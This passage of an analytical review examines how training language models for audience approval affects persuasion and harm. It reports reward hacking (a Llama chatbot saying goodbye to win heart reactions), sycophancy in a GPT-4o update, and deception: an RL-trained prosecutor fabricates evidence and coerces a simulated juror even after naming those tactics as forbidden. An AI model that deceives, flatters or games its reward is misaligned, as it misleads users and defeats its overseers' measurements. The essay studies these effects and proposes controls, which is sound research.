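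Rejection fine-tuning keeps the better of two drafts, which puts exact limits on both the gain and the harm. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of n drafts beats a single draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For two drafts, the limit is two-thirds, or an excess win rate of 16.7 points. No model in the main experiments reached half of that excess.

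For harm, the limit of roughly double the base rate is the extreme case of a more general formula. If a flagged message beats an unflagged one with probability q, the share of flagged messages among the winners is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are flagged, and the second covers mixed pairs. Setting q to 1 gives the limit, 2p − p². The true limit is probably lower, because some news articles presumably lead to invented figures more often than others. Flagged drafts will therefore tend to be paired with each other, leaving fewer mixed pairs for the readers to decide.

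If we assume that a model reproduces the harm rate of its training set exactly, we can work backwards from each result to the value of q it requires. The shifts below are in standard deviations.

| Harm, model and training | Harm rate | Gain shift | Harm shift | Contests that flagged messages must win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media disinformation, Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% → 4.79% | 0.27 | 0.46 | 146% |
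| Social media disinformation, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 1.66% → 3.97% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 121% |
| Misrepresentation, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.91% → 1.43% | 0.00 | 0.17 | 79% |
| Election disinformation, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% → 6.97% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 62% |
| Populism, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% → 30.01% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Misrepresentation, Llama, text feedback | 2.28% → 2.60% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 57% |
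| Populism, Llama, text feedback | 23.02% → 24.97% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 56% |
| Social media disinformation, Llama, text feedback | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.09 | −0.18 | 34% |

Most of these values are believable. Selection alone would account for the rise in populism if voters picked the more populist of two statements 56 to 58% of the time. Of the 20 results, 18 require values between 34% and 79%.

If selection alone produced the results in the first two rows, flagged posts would have had to win more than 100% of their contests, which is impossible. Either training did something besides selection or the measured rates are inaccurate. Inaccurate rates are a real possibility, because with a base rate of 2.70% the limit would be 5.3% and both results would fall below it. Even then, flagged posts would have to win nearly 90% of their contests to reach 4.79%, which seems high if their advantage comes from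 including an invented number.

### What could have added the rest

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. Fraser and colleagues trained two open models on ordinary questions and answers, and both became more willing to comply with unsafe requests. To test whether the training process itself was responsible, they had one of the models answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. This reduced its safety far less, and on one of the two sets of questions the model became slightly safer after the first pass.

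Rejection fine-tuning also trains a model on its own writing, and El and Zou made only one pass through the data, so the process alone probably added little. Text feedback, however, includes readers' comments written by GPT-4o-mini, and new material of this kind caused the damage in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. This might help explain why text feedback raised Qwen's disinformation more than rejection fine-tuning did, though the difference is only eight posts and may be due to chance.

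The model may also have learned to include more figures. The probe flags a post if any number in it is unsupported. If 2% of a model's figures are wrong, the probe will flag 2% of posts with one figure each, but 5.9% of posts with three. The rate nearly triples although each figure is no more likely to be wrong. The public still receives more false numbers, but the remedy would be to have the model check its figures, and there would be no reason to think it had become more willing to mislead. Wei and colleagues similarly ask whether their courtroom model fabricates evidence deliberately or fails to notice that a claim has no support.

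The limit on selection doesn't rule out a habit like this, because a model could learn it from accurate posts and then produce inaccurate ones.

Finally, the probe's own mistakes could have produced some of the rise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from medical testing:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

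Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful texts that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. El and Zou's validation is too small to estimate either rate reliably. Correcting for its error rates of one in ten would give untrained Qwen a true disinformation rate of −10%, which is impossible. The judge flagged only 1.66% of posts before training, so its real false-positive rate can't be higher than that.

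Suppose the probe's false-positive rate was 1% before training, with a sensitivity of 90%. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1% after training, the true rate rose from 0.7% to 4.3%, almost sixfold, and the published figure understates the relative rise. If training changed the posts' style and this raised the false-positive rate to 4.2%, the true rate did not rise. A style with more figures could plausibly do this. For example, the probe might flag a post that changed "two in three" to 67%.

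Judges treat different models' writing differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model mark two other models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's raw marks showed a 4.6-point gap in favour of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model's output before comparing the models. For Qwen, a good first step would be to read the 66 or so flagged posts from before and after training. That would take an afternoon and show how many were false alarms, but not how many bad posts the probe had missed.

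### The missing control

El and Zou compare each trained model with the untrained one, so everything that changed during training counts as an effect of competition. To isolate the effect of competition, they could use the same pairs to train one more model on a randomly chosen draft from each pair and another on the draft that lost.

Each pair contributes one winner and one loser, so the harm rates of the two sets must average to the base rate. If selection explains the rise, a model trained on winners should become more harmful, one trained on losers should become less harmful by about the same amount, and one trained on random drafts should not change. If harm rises in all three, fine-tuning is responsible. If harm rises far more after training on winners than the winners' own harm rate can explain, the model has generalised from something else in them.

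The votes already exist, and five runs on random drafts and five on losing drafts for Qwen's social media task would take only 10 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

The closest published control is in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). They took models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance by confirming users' wrong arithmetic, and trained them further on answers chosen from the models' own output, without an audience. In one method, the model wrote three answers to each question, and they kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability. As a control, they trained the same kinds of models on a single answer per question, with no selection.

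Sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points with the control but rose by 4.2 points when the models chose their most confident answers. It also rose when an outside reward model chose the answers, which is closer to what El and Zou did. Selection therefore seems to have caused the rise in sycophancy. Reward hacking, however, fell by 7.1 points even with the control, and in one test the scores used for selection had almost no relation to which answers were reward hacks. Without the control, readers would naturally have credited selection with both changes.

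Africa and Mani also measured compliance with harmful requests, which none of their methods was designed to change. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, a relative increase of more than 3,600%, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The consistency across runs is much better evidence of a real effect than the percentage, which is so large mainly because the models started close to zero.

None of this applies directly to El and Zou's models, which began with low harm rates and learned from simulated readers. But it suggests that a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that competition for approval caused a harm. The rises in populism and in Qwen's disinformation are probably both real, but selection could account for all of the rise in populism, and we can't tell from the tables how much of the rise in disinformation came from the readers' preferences.

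### Rare harms and large audiences

The 188.6% rise looks more dramatic than it is because the base rate is low, but the extra posts can still do harm. At Qwen's rates, a million posts would include about 16,600 flagged ones before training and 47,900 after. A company that spot-checked 100 posts would expect to find about two before and five after, and might well see nothing unusual. The relative rise is the natural measure for fact-checkers who had to correct every flagged post, because their work would almost triple.

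Even the smallest rises could matter at scale if they are real. Llama's increase in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60%, would mean 3,200 more misleading pitches per million. But each test used only 1,024 pitches, so the 95% interval for the change runs from about 10,000 fewer misleading pitches per million to 17,000 more. A company would need to test roughly 19,000 pitches from each version of the model to tell whether a rise of that size was real.

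## Training models to persuade people and simulated jurors

El and Zou's models produced so few flagged texts that we can't tell whether readers favoured the false figures or just didn't mind them. Two experiments on persuasion provide far more data. In one, researchers had language models talk with real people and checked nearly half a million of the models' claims. In the other, researchers trained models against a simulated juror and counted the pieces of evidence the models invented. In both, greater persuasiveness usually came with more falsehoods, but the researchers reached different conclusions about whether the falsehoods helped to persuade. If they did, a developer who removes them also loses some of the gain in persuasiveness.

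### Political conversations with real people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to move them towards a given position, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. The figures below are from the preprint.

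GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues count a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. All of these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the checker may be less reliable on messages from other models.

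The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained Meta's Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. The second left the language model unchanged and used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

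| Comparison | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with and without reward-model selection | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models with and without supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Reward-model selection raised persuasion and inaccuracy by about two points each, but these figures aren't directly comparable because persuasion is measured on an opinion scale and inaccuracy as a share of claims. In relative terms, persuasion rose much more than inaccuracy. Selection increased the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect by roughly half, from about 6 points to about 9. Around 30% of that model's claims were already inaccurate, so another 2.22 points would be a relative rise of only about 7%. Choosing among 12 drafts can change a model's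 output a great deal, so the small rise in inaccuracy suggests that the reward model only slightly favoured inaccurate replies.

Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate, presumably because many of the conversations they imitated came from the better-informed GPT-4o, but it did not make them measurably more persuasive. By contrast, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that fine-tuning a small Llama model on persuasive arguments did make it more persuasive. When 835 Americans read political arguments written by versions of the model, this fine-tuning increased the average change in attitude by 73%, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. Their starting point was unusual, though, because they had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop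 it refusing requests. They also didn't measure accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether the extra persuasion came with more falsehoods.

Accuracy fell most between the two versions of GPT-4o, while persuasiveness rose. But OpenAI had retrained the model for its own purposes, by methods it does not disclose, so the comparison doesn't show that training for persuasion caused either change.

In the study *Science* published in December 2025, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones given the same basic chat training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them went with 1.83 more points of persuasion. Greater ability can therefore improve both persuasion and accuracy. The trade-off between the two appeared when the researchers pushed a given model towards persuasion by prompting or selection. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford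 and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, summarised this too broadly as a tendency for more persuasive models to be less accurate.

### How many falsehoods a listener hears

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would persuade most, then examined the 500 that ranked highest. The table compares these with the average condition in the study. The figures in the last two rows are products of the published averages, so they are approximate.

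| Measure | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points | 1.7 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% | 1.9 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 | 3.3 |

Someone could truthfully report that persuasion rose by 69% while falsehoods rose by more than 600%, that the share of accurate claims fell from 84% to 70%, or that listeners heard three times as many accurate claims as before.

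Inaccurate claims rose sevenfold because the number of claims rose nearly fourfold and the share that were inaccurate nearly doubled. If that share had stayed at 16%, a conversation with 22.1 claims would have contained about 3.5 inaccurate ones, so the rise in the number of claims would by itself account for a little under half of the increase. The rest comes from the higher share of inaccurate claims, which adds more falsehoods when a conversation contains more claims. The number of falsehoods is probably the better measure of harm for a listener who remembers individual facts. The share is more useful for a listener deciding whether to believe the next sentence, and by that measure the harm grew only slightly more than the gain in relative terms.

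This is a comparison between kinds of conversation, and no single model went from the first column to the second through training.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Information density, the number of checkable claims, was the best predictor of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found. They gave the models eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

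The same strategy reduced accuracy. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A plausible reason is that a model starts with its most reliable facts and has to use less reliable ones as it makes more claims.

If so, inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims, and two further tests seem to support this. First, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Second, they compared all the study's conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

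The first test is weak because the instruction barely changed the model's behaviour. In a conversation with 20 claims, a rise of 2.51 points in the share of false claims is about half an extra false claim. If each claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion, that half claim would be expected to add about 0.15 points, which is too small for the experiment to detect.

The second test is more informative but easy to misread. It suggests that inaccurate claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones, but the two may be equally persuasive. If so, removing the 6.6 inaccurate claims from the most persuasive conversations would reduce their 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, unless the model could replace those claims with accurate ones.

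A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same. It set AI models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, the AI moved people's opinions 4.1 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage disappeared. These limits also gave people more time to think, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result.

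In that experiment, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so an audience like this neither rewards nor punishes falsehood itself. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was also barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up, so people did not notice the difference.

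### A prosecutor with a limited file of evidence

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which can apply much stronger optimisation pressure than choosing among drafts. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with about four and eight billion parameters, on 1,121 Old Bailey cases and tested them on another 100. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had already shown that such training can make a small model much more persuasive to a simulated listener. Cheng and You measured how much the listener's view changed and how much relevant information the messages contained, but neither measure would reveal a fabrication.

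Fabrications are easier to find in the courtroom because each case has a numbered list of evidence, which the prosecutor sees but the juror does not. In a separate step, the language model that played the juror compared the prosecutor's arguments with the full list. It counted as fabricated any specific person, object, document, date or number that appeared in neither the evidence nor the case background. It did not count bad inferences or exaggerated conclusions.

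Wei and colleagues used two versions of the juror. The neutral juror began with a 50% belief in the defendant's guilt. The stubborn one began at 10%, and they prompted it to discount weak arguments and demand "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". Over 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor's average effect on the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger one's rose from 0.37 to 0.86.

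Against the stubborn juror, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and, in a trial from before the First World War, surveillance video from a pub. By the end of training, 73% of games against the neutral juror contained a fabrication, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The larger model also fabricated more than twice as many claims as before in tasks outside the training, where it played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

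Whether fabrication grew faster than persuasion depends on how persuasion is measured. A belief that starts at 10% can rise by at most 90 points, and the prosecutors had almost reached that limit, while the number of fabrications had no limit. In the smaller model's games, the juror's average final belief rose from 59% to 96%. In odds, that is a rise from 1.4:1 to 24:1, a 17-fold increase, which is larger than the roughly sixfold increase in fabrications.

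The result changes again if we count types of tactic instead of individual fabrications. Wei and colleagues defined 11 misaligned tactics, such as misrepresenting evidence, threatening the juror or dictating what the juror should believe. The average number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%, while the belief shift rose by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Whether harm rose faster than persuasion therefore depends on whether a prosecutor who tells six lies does six times as much harm as one who tells a single lie.

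The fabrication counts also depend heavily on the model that did the counting. In a check of 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of that model's judgements on the 11 tactics, but they saw those judgements before giving their own, which probably raised agreement. None of the 30 games came from the prosecutors that fabricated most, those trained only to move the juror.

### Which tactics the juror rewarded

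To find out what the training was rewarding, Wei and colleagues searched 8,800 arguments for 42 tactics, the 11 misaligned ones and 31 they considered legitimate. Simply comparing the juror's belief with and without each tactic could have been misleading, because a prosecutor might fabricate more in cases with weak evidence, which would make fabrication look ineffective.

They therefore removed the average differences between cases, and between combinations of model and prompt, from both the juror's final belief and the record of tactics used. The correlation between the remaining variation in each shows whether a tactic went with a higher belief than usual for that case and that kind of prosecutor. Belief coercion, misrepresentation and false information had some of the highest correlations. Logical appeals and anchoring, in which the speaker sets an initial reference point for the juror,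 also had high correlations.

These correlations help explain the training result, since the covariance rule predicts that traits correlated with reward will become more common. They do not prove that the fabrications persuaded the juror, because an argument with an invented witness may also be longer, more confident or contain more real evidence. Wei and colleagues did not adjust for the number of claims, and that adjustment was the crucial step in the political study.

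That difference could explain much of the disagreement. If a fabricated claim persuades exactly as well as a true one, adding a fabrication helps only because it adds a claim. Fabrication will then show an effect unless the analysis holds the total number of claims constant, so both findings can be correct. Wei and colleagues could test this without running another game, because their checking model also recorded which real items of evidence each prosecutor used. They could compare how much the juror's belief rose with each real item and with each invented one.

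### When a speaker runs out of true things to say

Another likely explanation is that the prosecutor has fewer true claims to draw on. In a conversation about public policy, a model can use everything it learned in training, and most positions have some real evidence behind them. The prosecutor has only a short list of facts, some of which may help the defence. Once it has used the good ones, the easiest way to add a claim is to invent it. A stubborn juror who demands decisive proof makes the shortage worse, which fits the higher rate of fabrication with that juror.

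The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against one lowered belief by 12.9 points.

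The researchers then repeated the experiment but instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in the conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories were nearly as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

The number of claims can't easily explain this result, because GPT-4o made an average of 12.6 relevant checkable claims before the instruction and 12.0 after it, across both kinds of conversation. The instruction mainly changed how many of those claims were true, and persuasion fell sharply only on the side that had few true arguments available. The instruction may also have made the model more cautious in tone, and the two experiments used separate groups of people. But this is a much stronger test than telling Llama to fabricate, because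 the share of false claims changed by 17 points here and by only 2.5 points in the Llama test.

The courtroom and the political conversations also had different audiences, though this difference may be smaller than it appears. The juror's prompt included a guarantee that anything the prosecutor revealed was "always true", even though the prosecutor might leave evidence out. An invented witness therefore counted in full. People in the political studies had no such guarantee, yet they hardly noticed inaccurate claims either. The listener's ability to check claims may matter more than whether the listener is human. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, where training in a company's favour produced no clear increase in deception, the simulated customer could look up its own record and the company's policy. It also trusted the agent less after catching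 a false claim. That experiment differed from the courtroom in many other ways, including a shorter training run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The strength of training probably matters too. A reward model that chooses among 12 drafts can only pick something the language model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning makes a successful tactic more common in the next batch, where it can earn reward again. This could explain why fabrication became nearly universal in the simulated courtroom, while reward-model selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only two points. Neither study ran both methods on the same task, so we can't say how much of the difference this explains.

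Training against a different audience can also reward different skills. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), Cheng, Shen and colleagues, who assembled the Old Bailey cases, trained persuaders against a mixture of simulated listeners that updated their beliefs in different ways. These persuaders changed beliefs more than ones trained only against ideally rational listeners. Case studies suggest that the persuaders did so by stressing causal links, anticipating objections and handling weak evidence more carefully. These are legitimate techniques, but a handful of examples can't show how often the models also made things up.

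The shortage of true material seems to me the most convincing of these explanations, mainly because of the conspiracy experiment. A direct test would be to give the same prosecutor a longer file of genuine evidence and see whether it fabricated less.

### Lying and failing to notice

A fabricated claim may be a deliberate deception or a mistake. To try to distinguish the two, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model at each of these stages whether the claims were true. In one version of the question, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the trial up to just before the fabrication, and the judge asked it to answer truthfully.

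Deception is a reasonable explanation when a model rejects a claim it used in court, but the model may have believed a claim it accepts. Both patterns appeared. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the model were worse than earlier ones at recognising any given set of fabrications. All versions made more errors when returned to the prosecutor's role.

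The test has some weaknesses. A model trained to secure convictions may insist during a trial that its evidence is genuine even if it can tell that the evidence is fake, so a wrong answer at that point doesn't prove an honest mistake. Every statement was also false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would seem to have lost the ability to recognise fabrications. Including real evidence would have distinguished a bias towards "true" from a lost ability.

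In a later experiment, Wei and colleagues added a second training task in which the prosecutor had to tell real evidence from fabrications. The models became nearly perfect at this task, but used about as many misaligned tactics in court as before. Failing to recognise fabrications therefore can't be the main reason the models were dishonest. As long as the reward depended only on the juror's belief, it gave the models no incentive to avoid fabrications they could recognise.

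### What it costs to keep the prosecutor honest

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to behave. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, which reduced misaligned tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger before any reinforcement learning. They also had the prosecutors first imitate 614 demonstration arguments that used no misaligned tactics. Demonstrations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, together with the list, reduced misaligned tactics by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger. With demonstrations the models wrote themselves, the reductions were 19% and 27%.

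These improvements faded once the models trained on the juror's belief, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In some cases, the prosecutor correctly identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument. The truth-only instruction worked much better in Costello and colleagues' experiment, where no training worked against the instruction.

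The penalty of 0.3 for each type of misaligned tactic was the more lasting remedy. It is steep because a tactic then increases the model's reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps.

| Model and preparation | Change in misaligned tactics per game | Change in the juror's belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no demonstrations | −56.7% | +27.3% |
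| Larger model, no demonstrations | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Larger model, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without a penalty, the belief shift rose by 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger. With a penalty but no demonstrations, the smaller model kept roughly a third of its gain and the larger roughly a fifth. The comparison is inexact because the penalised models also had the list of tactics in their prompts and trained for twice as long.

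The rest of the gain did not necessarily depend on dishonesty. Adding good demonstrations to the penalty nearly doubled the larger model's gain and further reduced its misaligned tactics. Evidently there were honest ways to persuade the juror that the model had not found by itself. A company that tried only the penalty would have overestimated how much of the gain it had to give up to keep the model honest.

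The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's belief, more than it reduced distortions of the evidence. One possible reason is that the penalty counted types of tactic, not individual falsehoods. A prosecutor lost 0.3 for its first fabrication and nothing more for the next five, so the penalty gave it no reason to stop after inventing one piece of evidence. Wei and colleagues already extract each fabricated claim separately, so they could penalise each one and test whether the number of fabrications falls further.

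## Facebook's feed and chatbots tuned to user approval

Wei and colleagues measured how much their prosecutor relied on dishonest tactics by penalising those tactics and seeing how much persuasion remained. Facebook did something similar in 2020, on a site with billions of users, when it stopped treating anger as a reason to promote a post. Misinformation reportedly fell, and people were as active on the site as before. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT was less encouraging, because many users seemed to like the flattery that the company later tried to remove. Neither company published a harm rate for these changes, so the evidence on real products is incomplete, and some of the clearest measurements come from simulations.

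### What Facebook's formula rewarded

In 2016, Facebook added five reactions to its like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, the formula that orders posts in the news feed gave each reaction the weight of five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported this from internal company documents in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other on the site. It reasoned that a post had made a stronger impression on people who chose an emoji than on those who only tapped "like".

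An overhaul in 2018, called Meaningful Social Interactions, rewarded conversation even more. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* describes a document in which a post earned one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare, and 15 for a comment. Comments and reshares that included a photo, video or link earned 30. The real system predicted how each user would respond to each post and used thousands of other signals. On points alone, a post with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 comments earns 260, while a post with 100 likes earns only 100, even though more than twice as many people responded to it.

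The formula counted disgust the same as enthusiasm, so when people commented to complain about a post, Facebook treated this as interest and showed them more posts like it. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

People who wrote posts also adapted. A Polish political party told Facebook that the 2018 change had forced it to move from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. If the party was right, the formula affected what people wrote as well as which posts spread. Much of the extra reach from negative posts would then have been a positional gain.

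### Removing the reward for anger

Facebook cut the value of every reaction to 1.5 likes in early 2020. That September, it cut the value of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Company data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one of the documents, users' level of activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus concluded that "there wasn't a trade-off after all".

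This reverse experiment helps show whether the gain depends on the harm. If a company removes a reward and misinformation falls while engagement holds steady, the lost misinformation can't have been contributing much to engagement.

Critics said the *Post* had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all the new reactions had the same weight, although the *Post*'s headline singled out anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed.

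The weekly counts in a 2020 document support the critics on this point. People clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. With each "love" or "angry" worth five likes, "angry" clicks supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. At 1.5 likes each, they supplied about 0.8%.

But these averages don't show how much the change affected the posts that caused the trouble. Suppose a post had 1,000 likes and 1,000 angry reactions. Just before the final cut, anger supplied 1,500 of the 2,500 points the post got from these buttons, so the cut removed 60% of those points. Across the whole site, the same change removed less than 1% of the points. This could explain how misinformation fell while total activity stayed the same.

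The evidence has some large gaps. Merrill and Oremus give no figure for the fall in misinformation, and they don't say how long the data scientists tracked activity or whether they used a randomly chosen comparison group. The same overhaul changed the value of other reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to game the system. Most importantly, the overhaul removed only the last 1.5 points for anger, not the whole emphasis on reactions, comments and reshares. It is good evidence that Facebook could remove one harmful incentive with little loss of user activity, but it doesn't show how much activity depended on the rest of the formula.

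When an angry post moved down the feed, another post took its place, so Facebook kept the user's attention while the angry post's publisher lost readers. A platform can therefore do without a harmful practice that individual competitors on it still depend on.

### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot can't always swap out harmful content the way a feed can, because the reply that pleases a user may also be the one that misleads them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

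OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing rewards. It had also made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Adding a useful signal can lead training to reward flattery. Suppose a flattering reply loses two points on the main signal and gains three on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the reply still loses overall. If the two have equal weight, it gains overall, and training makes flattery more common.

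The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the responses. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users had liked it. The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback on Monday.

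Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. After the rollback, OpenAI's staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

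No one has published the size of the gain in daily return visits. OpenAI did not publish a sycophancy rate for HH or its predecessor, so we cannot calculate whether flattery rose faster than engagement. We can say only that, by the company's own account, both rose.

OpenAI's rollback doesn't work as a reverse experiment like Facebook's, because the company returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. In August, OpenAI replaced that version with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

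That 5% was a target, not an estimate of the loss caused by the safer model. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and OpenAI was also facing stronger competitors. Still, the company's managers evidently believed they had lost something users valued. This is weak evidence that the competitive gain sometimes depends on the harmful behaviour, or at least on a warmth that is hard to separate from it.

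### A live test with published figures

Meta has published the kind of figures missing from the OpenAI case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using the heart reactions people gave to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained the Llama model with this reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

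They produced a baseline version with no weight on hearts, a moderate version with a weight of 0.1 and an aggressive version with 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

| Version | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" per 100,000 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
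| Baseline | 100 | 720 | n/a |
| Moderate | 110 | 2,000 | −4% |
| Aggressive | 128 | 2,800 | −16% |

The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, so replies containing a goodbye had received more hearts. The model learned to say goodbye more often, even when nobody was leaving. In some conversations, the aggressive version answered every unclear message with another goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

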